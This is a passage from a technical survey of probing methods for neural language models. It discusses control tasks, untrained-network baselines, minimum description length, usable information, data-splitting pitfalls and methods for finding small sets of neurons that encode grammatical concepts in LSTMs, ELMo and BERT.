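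Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, because knowing a language includes having memorised many words. The control score also depends on the network, since a probe can memorise a word's label only if the state reveals which word it is. This problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where a probe that prompts the language model reached 74.5% on random labels. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper had suggested the opposite.

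A linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first LSTM layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to decode from the first layer, and that the probe uses it to predict the part of speech.

Giving each word a random label is the wrong control for many concepts in recurrent networks, such as the length so far, because the current word is almost no help in predicting them. Belinkov also notes that the method suits properties of words better than properties of sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to sequences. The study trained probes on transformers to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run would lead to the right answer, which happens more often for states from early positions.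 One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had decoded more than position. The same shuffle would suit an LSTM probe for a concept that becomes more common later in a sequence.

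*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still follows the original method for parts of speech, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

### Untrained networks

Another control keeps the real labels and replaces the trained weights with random ones. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares an untrained LSTM with LSTMs trained on tasks including language modelling and translation. Its probes have a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and predict either the part of speech or a "supertag", one of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table gives percentage accuracies for the first LSTM layer. The language model combines a left-to-right and a right-to-left LSTM.

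| Concept | Share of labelled sentences used | Commonest label for each word | Untrained LSTM | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the labelled sentences, the untrained LSTM is only 3 points behind on parts of speech. With 1% of them, it is 20 points behind and does worse than guessing each word's most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of examples memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To check this, they trained probes to identify a word a few steps away from the current one. These probes did better on the untrained LSTM than on any trained one,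 so training had made the exact neighbouring words harder to decode, even though it made grammar easier to decode.

A random LSTM can remember words because its gates are half open. Zhang and Bowman drew all the weights from between −0.1 and 0.1 and set the biases to zero. With weights this small, the sums that enter the gates stay close to zero, so the gates stay close to σ(0) = 0.5, and tanh hardly changes the small numbers it receives. If we ignore the feedback from the previous hidden state, each step halves the cell state and adds half of Wxₜ, where W is a random matrix and xₜ is the vector for the current word:

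cₜ ≈ ½Wxₜ + ¼Wxₜ₋₁ + ⅛Wxₜ₋₂ + …

The cell state therefore contains the current word and fainter copies of the earlier ones. In a space of several hundred dimensions, random vectors for different words are nearly perpendicular, so the copies interfere little with one another. The feedback we ignored multiplies the older words' vectors by a second random matrix at every step, which changes their directions and should help a probe tell an old word from a recent one.

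Echo state networks use this effect deliberately. Their recurrent weights are random and fixed, and training changes only the output layer. Designers usually scale the recurrent matrix so that its largest eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value, which in most cases makes the influence of old inputs fade. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) use Cover's 1965 theorem to help explain why linear classifiers do well on such states. The theorem shows that patterns are more likely to be linearly separable after a non-linear mapping into a high-dimensional space.

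They tested random encoders on Conneau and colleagues' ten tasks, five of which appear below. Each random encoder took pretrained word vectors as input and produced a 4,096-dimensional sentence vector. InferSent is an LSTM trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and SkipThought is a GRU trained to predict neighbouring sentences.

| What the probe predicts | Random projection, no recurrence | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
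|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 64.4 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Number of the subject | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Whether two words are swapped | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Whether two clauses are swapped | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

An LSTM with random weights scores only 0.2 points below InferSent's 86.8% on tense, so nearly all of InferSent's score must come from the word vectors rather than from what it learned about tense. Sensitivity to word order needs recurrence, but the recurrent weights don't have to be trained, since the echo state network detected swapped words better than InferSent did.

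A probe's accuracy also depends on the number of dimensions it reads. A probe identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained scored 87.5% on 300-dimensional combined word vectors and 97.1% when the word vectors were first randomly projected to 4,096 dimensions. The projection can't add information about the sentence, but it gives the probe more weights to fit. A fair baseline therefore has as many neurons as the trained network.

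Chrupała and colleagues found that phonemes also became easier to decode in the higher layers of an untrained GRU speech encoder, but not in those of an untrained transformer. Each GRU layer mixes the current sound with what came just before, and stacking layers repeats this mixing. When the researchers averaged the states over a whole utterance, the untrained GRU's values largely cancelled out, and probes did better on the trained network than on the untrained one from the first recurrent layer onward.

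If a trained and an untrained network score the same, training isn't needed to explain the probe's success. The trained network may still use the concept, because information that an untrained network preserves can be as useful as information that takes training to extract. Probes with equal scores can also rely on different information. When Hewitt and Liang put an untrained LSTM layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, a linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly, almost as many as on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained layer, compared with 31.4 on ELMo's, so the probe on the untrained layer probably relied more on recognising words.

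### How many bits the labels cost

Zhang and Bowman separated trained from untrained networks by giving the probe fewer examples, and Hewitt and Liang separated real from random labels by making the probe smaller. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine accuracy and effort in one number, the description length. This is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit all the labels to a receiver, when both know the states but only the sender knows the labels. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a good probe shortens the message, but the receiver also needs the probe to decode it.

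In the "online" version, both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their states).

K is the number of possible labels, and tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i. The first block is sent without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label. Later blocks are sent using probes, where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

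As a made-up example, take 80 yes-or-no labels in four blocks, once for a real concept and once for a control task.

| Block | Number of labels | Bits per label, real concept | Bits per label, control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total bits | 80 labels | 23 | 40 |

The two probes are equally good in the last block, so testing the finished probes would show no difference. The message for the control task is still 74% longer, because its probe took longer to learn.

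Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, control labels (%) | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags, but the random labels took 75% more bits to encode. Across ten probe designs tested on these vectors, accuracy gave a misleading comparison in eight, while this encoding length, called the description length, gave the right one in all ten.

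Trained and untrained networks also differed more in description length than in accuracy. On another corpus, probes for parts of speech reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors, but their description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

A second version of the method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes neurons that the probe doesn't need. For ELMo's first layer, this left 55 and 35 neurons in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the control labels. The two versions usually rank networks the same way, but not always. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same entity, the online code was shorter for ELMo's trained second layer than for the random one (55 kilobits against 65), but the variational code was slightly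 shorter for the random one (54.3 against 56.8).

The result still depends on the type of probe and the amount of labelled data. It also mixes how well a concept can be decoded with how quickly a probe learns to decode it. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for reporting accuracy and complexity together, because either is easy to game when reported alone.

### Information for a limited reader

Pimentel and colleagues raise a deeper problem. A state R can't contain more information about a concept z than the input S it is computed from:

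I(z; R) ≤ I(z; S).

If every input leads to a different state, one could in principle recover the input from the state, so the state contains as much information about the concept as the input does. A perfect probe would then give the same result for every such network, trained or untrained, because it would measure only how well the text determines the concept.

The assumption that different inputs produce different states is mild for real-valued vectors and a countable set of sentences. It fails for a recurrent network of fixed size and precision that reads sequences of any length, because the network has finitely many states and must map some different inputs to the same one. A perfect probe could detect this loss of information. For single sentences, though, the objection still largely holds.

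Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show that real probes are far from perfect. The researchers estimated how much more BERT's states reveal about parts of speech than context-free word vectors do. The true difference can't be negative if the states reveal which word they belong to, but the estimate was negative in six of eleven languages, for example −0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of learning the mapping from states to parts of speech with limited data, and call for a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

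Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply such a definition. Let V be the set of predictors that a reader may use, such as all logistic regressions. The reader's remaining uncertainty about z is the lowest average cost that any predictor in V can achieve:

H_V(z | s) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(z | s).

The usable information is how much seeing the state reduces this loss, I_V(s → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | s). If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information. Suppose the input is two random bits and the concept is whether they differ. The bits determine the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A logistic regression on the two bits can do no better than guess, so its usable information is 0. If a network computes the answer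 and stores it in one neuron, a logistic regression on that neuron has 1 bit of usable information.

This is a good reply to the objection, since probing is meant to find out what the network has made easy to read. For linear predictors with errors of fixed size, usable information is proportional to R², so the R² of 0.998 that Liu and colleagues reported for the step number already measures it. However, every result depends on V. The 64-neuron GRUs that stored sequences by magnitude would have almost no usable information for a linear predictor, although they could repeat the sequences.

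Usable information also allows a cleaner comparison with the input. The usual method subtracts the score of a probe that reads only a baseline B, such as the current word's vector, from the score of a probe that reads only the state. This penalises a state for discarding facts that B already supplies. *Conditional probing* instead gives B to both probes and measures

I_V(s → z | B) = H_V(z | B) − H_V(z | B, s).

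With the usual subtraction, ELMo's first layer added 0.20 bits of information about coarse parts of speech and its second layer added 0.16. With conditional probing, they added 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the second layer's apparent deficit therefore came from information that the word's own vector already provides, which helps explain why selectivity and accuracy ranked the two layers differently. For grammatical dependency labels, a larger gap remained, with 1.00 bits for the first layer and 0.87 for the second.

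In a left-to-right recurrent network, the current input is a natural choice for B. Anything the state adds beyond that input must come from memory or from computation that makes the input easier to decode. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same conditional measure to compare whole representations.

### A concept the network has no use for

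A concept can pass all these tests and still be irrelevant to the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) show this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using bidirectional LSTMs that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so the main verbs' tense could not help with the judgement, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both groups for tense, where guessing scores 50%.

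| Word vectors | Sentence vector | Ordinary pairs (%) | Past tense only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Average of states | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Pretrained | Last state | 80.4 | 78.4 |
| Learned from scratch | Average of states | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Learned from scratch | Last state | 63.9 | 62.9 |

The probes decoded the concept about as well when it was useless as when it was potentially useful. They can't have succeeded by memorising particular verbs, because their training and test data shared no target words. Most of the score came from the pretrained word vectors, but the probes still scored above chance without them.

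In the natural-language version, tense may still have been of some use to the network, because the automatic tense labels matched those of the original probing dataset only 89% of the time and other verbs in the sentences could still vary in tense. A synthetic task removes this doubt. The network reads two strings of a's and b's and decides whether they begin with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random place after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so the c had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still tell well above chance whether a string contained a c.

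The experiments with untrained networks suggest why. An LSTM with random weights already preserves much of its input, and training puts little pressure on it to remove information that does no harm. How much of this information survives depends partly on the number of neurons. When Ravichander and colleagues varied the LSTM's size from 10 to 600 neurons, its accuracy on the task hardly changed, but the irrelevant c was harder to decode from the smaller networks.

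They conclude that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, since a network can't use information it lacks. This holds only if the probe can read the network's encoding, and probes of the magnitude-coding GRUs failed on information those networks were shown to use. The method also requires training a new network for each concept, which is easy for a small LSTM but takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

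### Neighbouring steps of one sequence

In a recurrent network, how the data are split into training and test sets can inflate a score more than any choice of probe. Suppose a cell's forget gate stays at 0.9 and the amounts added at each step are independent. Values k steps apart then have a correlation of 0.9ᵏ, which is 0.9 for neighbours and still 0.35 at ten steps. If a researcher assigns time steps to the two sets at random, almost every test state has a similar state from a nearby time step in the training set, often with the same label.

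Suppose each of 100 long sequences has a random yes-or-no label attached to all its steps. A state of 650 neurons may contain enough detail for a probe to recognise the individual sequences, for instance from traces of their early words. If the steps are divided at random between training and test sets, the probe could score close to 100% on the held-out steps although the labels mean nothing, but its accuracy would fall to 50% on new sequences.

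The overlap also makes results look more precise than they are. For the cell above, an average over 1,000 consecutive values is only about as precise as one over 53 independent values. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole sequences.

A probe of a recurrent network needs most of the following baselines and precautions:

1. Hold out whole sequences, and for agents whole levels or houses. Remove duplicates that would appear on both sides of the split. The blocks of an online code should also consist of whole sequences.
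2. Report the score for always guessing the commonest label, and for guessing the commonest label for each current input.
3. Probe the current input alone, then the input and the state together. If the claim is about memory, the difference between these two scores matters most.
4. Train a probe on the step number alone, or shuffle the labels among states at the same step, in case the concept merely becomes more or less common as the sequence goes on.
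5. Run the same sequences through several untrained networks with the same design and number of neurons. State whether they keep the pretrained word vectors. A search for a few informative neurons also needs random sets of the same size for comparison.
6. Add a control task whose random labels match the suspected shortcut, with one label per word if the probe might memorise words and one per position if it might recognise positions.
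7. Repeat the real and control probes with 1%, 10% and all of the labelled sequences, or report description length.
8. If the network is small enough to retrain, train another copy on data in which the concept can't help, and probe that copy too.

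## How few neurons are enough: selection methods and results

To find out how few neurons carry a concept, researchers measure a probe's k-neuron accuracy, which is its accuracy when it uses only k chosen neurons. Choosing the best neurons is hard because a layer of 1,000 has about 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of ten, and in general no known method is guaranteed to find the best set quickly. Practical methods are approximate, so the reported number of neurons is usually an upper limit on how many are needed.

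### Looking at one neuron at a time

The oldest method is to inspect neurons by eye, as Karpathy and colleagues did to find their line-length and quotation cells. A quicker variant lists the words on which a neuron's value is highest. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) did this in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* for an LSTM that translates English into French. The top ten words for neuron 1925 were nine month names and "presidential", and those for neuron 1590 were all numbers. Neuron 1902 was strongly positive on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative on past-tense verbs.

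Such lists show only a neuron's most extreme activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons in transformer language models that respond to compound terms such as "social security" but not to either word in other contexts. They found many that seemed to do this almost perfectly, but on a much larger body of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Inspecting neurons individually also misses any concept that several neurons encode together.

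### Sentence length in a translation network

Shi and colleagues, who had found a length counter in an LSTM of four neurons, looked for one in a full-size translation network. They trained a network with two LSTM layers of 1,000 neurons each on 12 million pairs of English and French sentences. While it read test sentences, they recorded the cell state at 143,379 words, along with the number of words read so far. A linear regression on all of a layer's 1,000 neurons predicted this number with an R² of 0.990 in the first layer and 0.981 in the second.

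They searched for small sets in three ways. The simplest is to rank the neurons by their individual R² and take the top k. Greedy search starts with the best single neuron and repeatedly adds the one that raises the R² of the set most, which takes 9,955 regressions for a set of ten. Beam search works the same way but keeps several of the best sets at each step, so a set that starts poorly can still win. In the second layer, beam search found these sets:

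| Number of neurons | Neurons | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 109, 334 | 0.936 |
| 3 | 109, 334, 442 | 0.942 |
| 4 | 109, 334, 442, 53 | 0.947 |
| 5 | 109, 334, 442, 53, 46 | 0.951 |
| 6 | 109, 334, 442, 53, 46, 928 | 0.953 |
| 7 | 109, 334, 442, 53, 46, 433, 663 | 0.955 |

One neuron gives an R² of 0.89, five give 0.95 and ten give 0.958, still well below the whole layer's 0.981. Whether one neuron is enough depends on how much error is acceptable: if the number of words read so far had a standard deviation of 10, the typical error would be 3.3 words with neuron 109 alone, 2.1 with the set of seven and 1.4 with the whole layer.

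Neuron 928 is in the set of six neurons but not in the set of seven. The two sets therefore cannot both come from taking the top neurons in a single ranking, because the top seven would include the top six.

The three methods differ most in the first layer:

| How the ten neurons were chosen | R², first layer | R², second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest individual R² | 0.868 | 0.947 |
| Greedy search | 0.968 | 0.957 |
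| Beam search | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| All 1,000 neurons, for comparison | 0.990 | 0.981 |

Ten neurons chosen by greedy search predict length better in the first layer than in the second, which suggests that the first layer spreads length over fewer neurons. Choosing the ten individually best neurons suggests the opposite, because the first layer's ten predict length less well than neuron 109 of the second layer does alone.

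The R² of 0.868 is probably low because the ten individually best neurons make much the same errors, so each adds little to the others. Ten neurons with an R² of only 0.5 each would together reach 0.91 if their errors were independent.

A made-up example shows how the three methods can go wrong. Let z be the concept, with a variance of 1, and let four neurons contain the following:

| Neuron | Content | R² alone |
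|---|---|---|
| A | z plus noise with variance 0.5 | 0.67 |
| A′ | A plus a little more noise | 0.65 |
| B | z plus noise n with variance 1 | 0.50 |
| C | the noise n alone | 0.00 |

The two individually best neurons are A and A′. Using both gives an R² of 0.67, the same as A alone, because A′ adds no information about z. Greedy search picks A and then B, for an R² of 0.75. The best pair is B and C, because B minus C is exactly z. Beam search finds this pair if it keeps three sets after the first step, even though C alone does not predict z.

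In the translation network, beam search improved on greedy search by only 0.001. Combinations like B and C therefore seem to matter little there, and near copies like A and A′ probably explain most of the gap.

On a sample sentence, neurons 109 and 334 rose and fell in similar but not identical ways, which fits the gain of 0.042 from adding the second. Shi and colleagues did not report how well ten random neurons predict length, or how well an untrained network does. Their results show that a few neurons can be enough to predict length, but not how much of this concentration comes from training.

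### Ranking neurons by the weights of a probe

Greedy search is practical here because fitting a linear regression on a few neurons takes almost no time. Classifiers with many labels take longer to fit, so many researchers instead fit one probe to the whole state and rank the neurons by the absolute value of their weights.

Weights are comparable only if all the neurons vary on a similar scale. If a neuron's values were half as large, it would need twice the weight to contribute as much. Correlated neurons cause a more serious problem, and the result depends on how the probe penalises large weights. Dalvi and colleagues used the elastic-net loss,

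L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P_θ(zᵢ | sᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂².

The first term is the cross-entropy for predicting the label zᵢ from the state sᵢ. The L1 norm ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and ‖θ‖₂² is the sum of their squares. With λ₂ = 0, only the L1 penalty remains, which pushes most weights to zero.

Suppose two neurons are exact copies and their weights in the probe must sum to 1. The L1 penalty is 1 whether the weights are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5, so the probe may drop either copy. The squared penalty is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so it favours sharing the weight. A pure L1 probe therefore tends to select few neurons and leave out duplicates. A squared penalty keeps the duplicates but gives each a small weight, so ten copies of an excellent neuron can all rank below one mediocre neuron without copies. The elastic net combines the two penalties as a compromise.

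When a concept has many labels, such as parts of speech, the probe has a separate set of weights for each. Dalvi and colleagues combine these sets into a single ranking of neurons. For each label, they take the neurons with the largest weights until those weights make up, say, 1% of the label's total absolute weight. They put all these neurons at the top of the ranking, then keep raising the percentage and adding the newly selected neurons below until every neuron is ranked.

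The penalties λ₁ and λ₂ affect this ranking, but the probe's accuracy is a poor guide to choosing them. In Dalvi and colleagues' tests on English parts of speech, accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of small penalties, although different penalties can produce different rankings. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, automated the choice with the score

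S = 0.5(A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5(A_none − A).

A_top and A_bottom are the probe's accuracies when it reads only the top or bottom 20% of the neurons. A is its accuracy on all of them, and A_none is the accuracy of a probe without penalties. The penalties were chosen using this score, which rewards a large gap between A_top and A_bottom, so a large gap afterwards is weaker evidence that the ranking is good.

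### Part-of-speech tags in a byte-level network

In a master's project at the University of Freiburg, Carvalho used L1 probes to look for part-of-speech neurons in an LSTM with 2,048 neurons that predicted the next byte (for English, the next character) of Wikipedia articles. Carvalho labelled each byte with the part of speech of its word, gave spaces their own tag, and trained a separate logistic regression for each tag to distinguish its bytes from all others. Carvalho then picked the three neurons with the largest weights and fitted new classifiers to the top one, two or three of them. Each byte was assigned the tag whose classifier gave the highest output.

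| Labelled text | All neurons | One per tag | Two per tag | Three per tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 lines of Wikipedia, related tags merged | 0.873 | 0.526 | 0.604 | 0.617 |
| The same lines, tags kept separate | 0.839 | 0.399 | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| 500 lines of Wikipedia, related tags merged | 0.864 | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.617 |
| 1,000 newspaper sentences, related tags merged | 0.844 | 0.425 | 0.523 | 0.579 |

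Each tag has its own classifier, so the second column does not give the accuracy of a single neuron. With up to 18 tags after merging, the 0.526 may draw on 18 neurons and the 0.617 on 54. Merging related tags, such as singular and plural nouns, raised the score with one neuron per classifier from 0.399 to 0.526 on the same text, so the result also depends on how finely the tags divide the concept.

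Even the full probe can't get every byte right, because the LSTM reads from left to right. After the first letter of "record", nothing in the word itself indicates whether it will be a noun, a verb or something else.

Some single tags did much better. The classifier for "space" had an accuracy of 0.978 with three neurons. Its precision (the share of bytes it called spaces that really were) was 0.936, and its recall (the share of real spaces that it found) was 0.944. These figures are enough to work out how common spaces are. If p is the share of spaces in the text, the classifier misses 0.056p of all bytes and wrongly calls another 0.065p spaces. Its total error is 0.022, so

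0.121p = 0.022, and p ≈ 0.18.

A classifier that never predicted "space" would therefore have an accuracy of 0.82. Three neurons substantially reduce the error, from 18% to about 2%, but the task is easy because the current input byte gives the answer, so no memory is needed.

The base rate matters even more for rare tags. If a tag applies to 1% of bytes, a classifier that always outputs "no" has an accuracy of 0.99. Accuracy can therefore be high for separate tags but low for tagging as a whole. Tagging is also harder because the correct tag's classifier must give the highest output. Carvalho trained the classifiers separately and divided each one's output by the length of its weight vector before comparing them.

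Tags also differed in how their information was spread across neurons. For verbs, the weight of neuron 1961 stood out, and the neuron's value was usually negative inside a verb. No weight stood out for adverbs, and the top neuron could not identify them. The top neuron for "space" also predicted poorly on its own, although three neurons together gave a good result.

### Parts of speech and morphology in larger networks

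Dalvi and colleagues ranked the neurons of LSTM translation networks and LSTM language models, then kept only the top or bottom 10%. In one test, they left the probe unchanged and set all its other inputs to zero. This underestimates how much information the selected neurons contain, because the probe's weights were fitted using all the inputs. In another test, they trained a new probe on only the selected neurons.

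The table gives accuracies in per cent. The second column shows the result of giving each word its commonest label.

| Concept and network | Commonest label per word | All neurons | Top 10%, old probe | Top 10%, new probe | Bottom 10%, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts of speech, translation | 91.6 | 93.5 | 69.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| English parts of speech, language model | 91.6 | 92.9 | 54.2 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
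| German parts of speech, translation | 89.3 | 93.6 | 65.9 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| German parts of speech, language model | 89.3 | 92.3 | 39.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |
| French morphology, translation | 89.5 | 88.0 | 25.2 | 73.5 | 65.8 |
| French morphology, language model | 89.5 | 90.1 | 36.3 | 79.5 | 61.6 |
| German morphology, translation | 83.7 | 87.3 | 21.8 | 79.3 | 75.4 |
| German morphology, language model | 83.7 | 86.5 | 24.2 | 78.3 | 66.1 |

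A new probe trained on only the top tenth of neurons recovers most of the accuracy of a probe on all neurons for parts of speech, but less of it for morphology, which has more labels. It beats giving each word its most common label in only one row, German parts of speech in the translation network. In the other rows, the top tenth may contain little more than partial information about which word the network has just read.

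A new probe also does surprisingly well using only the lowest-ranked tenth of neurons, reaching 80.6% for English parts of speech in the translation network. A small set of neurons can therefore be enough to decode a concept without being necessary, because other neurons carry much of the same information.

For parts of speech and word meaning, the top tenth of neurons beat the bottom tenth by 12.8 points on average in the translation networks and by 25.5 in the language models. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation networks spread information more evenly. They also note that the comparison is confounded because their translation networks read in both directions and their language models in only one.

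The number of neurons that made up the top 25% of a label's weight varied between labels. Months of the year needed only a couple of neurons, the end of a sentence fewer than ten, and nouns, verbs and adjectives several dozen. This makes sense because a neuron can detect the few words in a small, closed class more easily than the varied members of an open one. The counts depend on the 25% cut-off and the penalties, so the differences between labels are more informative than the counts themselves.

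Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons without using labels. They trained several networks with the same design on different data and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network. Neurons that tracked a word's position in the sentence ranked near the top, and the method that used labels had selected the same ones. Because separately trained networks develop such similar neurons, a position neuron is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

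Durrani and colleagues looked for the smallest sufficient set of neurons in ELMo, which has 3,072 neurons in three layers, two of them LSTM layers. They ranked the neurons with an elastic-net probe, then trained new probes, adding 1% of the neurons each time, until the accuracy came close to that of a probe trained on all the neurons.

| Concept | Accuracy with all neurons (%) | Neurons needed to come within 0.5 points | Neurons needed to come within 2 points | Selectivity, all neurons | Selectivity, 0.5-point set |
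|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.5 | 368 | 153 | 19.8 | 38.5 |
| Position in a phrase | 93.1 | 983 | 614 | 18.1 | 26.2 |
| Supertag | 91.2 | 1,014 | 675 | 11.5 | 17.9 |

Allowing accuracy to fall by 2 points instead of 0.5 more than halves the number of neurons needed to decode parts of speech. With the 0.5-point limit, supertags need nearly three times as many neurons as parts of speech. Probes on the small sets have higher selectivity, so they can memorise fewer word labels. The small sets are therefore better evidence that ELMo encodes the concept, in addition to what they show about where it is encoded.

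Decoding parts of speech took 400 neurons in BERT, a transformer that is larger than ELMo, with 9,984 neurons in 13 layers. That is 4% of its neurons, compared with 12% for ELMo, but the absolute numbers are similar. Percentages can therefore make information look more concentrated in a larger network just because there are more neurons to leave out.

### Searching without training thousands of probes

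A greedy search with a probe that needs many rounds of training is expensive. To choose 50 of 768 neurons, one has to train almost 40,000 probes. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoid this with a probe that they fit only once. For each value v of the concept, such as past or present tense, they assume that the states follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μᵥ and covariance matrix Σᵥ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of v given a state h is then

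p(v | h) = p(v) N(h | μᵥ, Σᵥ) / Σᵤ p(u) N(h | μᵤ, Σᵤ),

where the sum runs over all the possible values u. To get the probe for neurons 5 and 17 alone, one keeps only entries 5 and 17 of each mean and the matching two-by-two block of each covariance matrix. No further training is needed. Greedy search can therefore test every candidate cheaply, and it adds the neuron that most improves the probability of the correct labels on held-out data.

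Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested the method on 36 languages, with fastText (fixed word vectors) and BERT, neither of which is recurrent. Most of the information about a grammatical property such as tense or case was in about 10 dimensions of fastText and 35 of BERT's final layer. Durrani and colleagues' figure of 368 is far larger, but it is the size of a single set that had to distinguish all the parts of speech almost as well as the full state. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues treated each property separately and stopped counting where further dimensions added little.

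They also preferred mutual information to accuracy, because accuracy can be high even when a probe finds almost no information. In Latin, their probe was right slightly more than 65% of the time, averaged over grammatical properties, but always guessing the most common value would have been right 65% of the time. The estimated mutual information was close to zero.

The method depends on the Gaussian assumption. If the distribution of an informative neuron's values has two separate peaks for the same tense, for example, the probe models the neuron badly and the search may miss it. The estimated information sometimes fell as the search added neurons, which can't happen to the true information. The researchers therefore report the best estimate for any subset of the selected neurons.

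Gurnee and colleagues searched for the provably best set of neurons with a cutting-plane algorithm, which solves a simplified version of the problem and adds constraints until no other set can be better. This is feasible only for small sets. For larger ones, they start with many neurons, fit a probe, keep the neurons with the largest weights, and repeat with fewer. Refitting each time helps with redundancy, because when one of two nearly identical neurons is removed, the other can take over its weight.

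To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first keep only the neurons whose average value differs most between examples with and without the concept. The proof of optimality therefore shows only that the chosen set is the best among those neurons. In the made-up example, neuron C has the same average whatever the value of z, so this filter could discard it, and the search would then miss the perfect pair.

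They also warn that a search for the smallest set can miss important neurons that duplicate the selected ones. Finding these duplicates requires repeatedly removing the selected neurons and searching again until the probe fails.

### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Researchers usually evaluate a ranking with the same kind of probe that produced it, so a high score could reflect a good ranking or a good probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two by swapping rankings between probes. They compared rankings from the weights of a linear probe, from the Gaussian search, and from a simple method that needs no probe. This method computes the average state for each value of a concept and ranks neurons by how much they differ between these averages.

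They gave each ranking to both a linear and a Gaussian probe, and also tried each ranking in reverse and a random order. The states came from multilingual BERT. Nine languages, 13 grammatical properties and three layers gave only 156 cases, because not every language has every property.

In almost half of the cases, every proper ranking did better than the random order and the random order did better than every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In a second group, the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own ranking. Much of this difference came from the probe, but a comparison of the two methods as complete packages would have suggested that the Gaussian method finds better neurons. The Gaussian probe was also less selective, so it may have gained some of its accuracy by memorising words. In a third group, the Gaussian assumption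 fitted badly and the linear probe did better even with a poor ranking.

A fair comparison of neuron rankings uses the same probe for all of them. With small sets, the linear probe did better on neurons chosen by the Gaussian search than on the top neurons in its own weight-based ranking, but with larger sets its own ranking was better. The Gaussian search tests every neuron individually at its first step, then considers a shrinking share of the possible sets as it adds neurons, so it works best for small sets.

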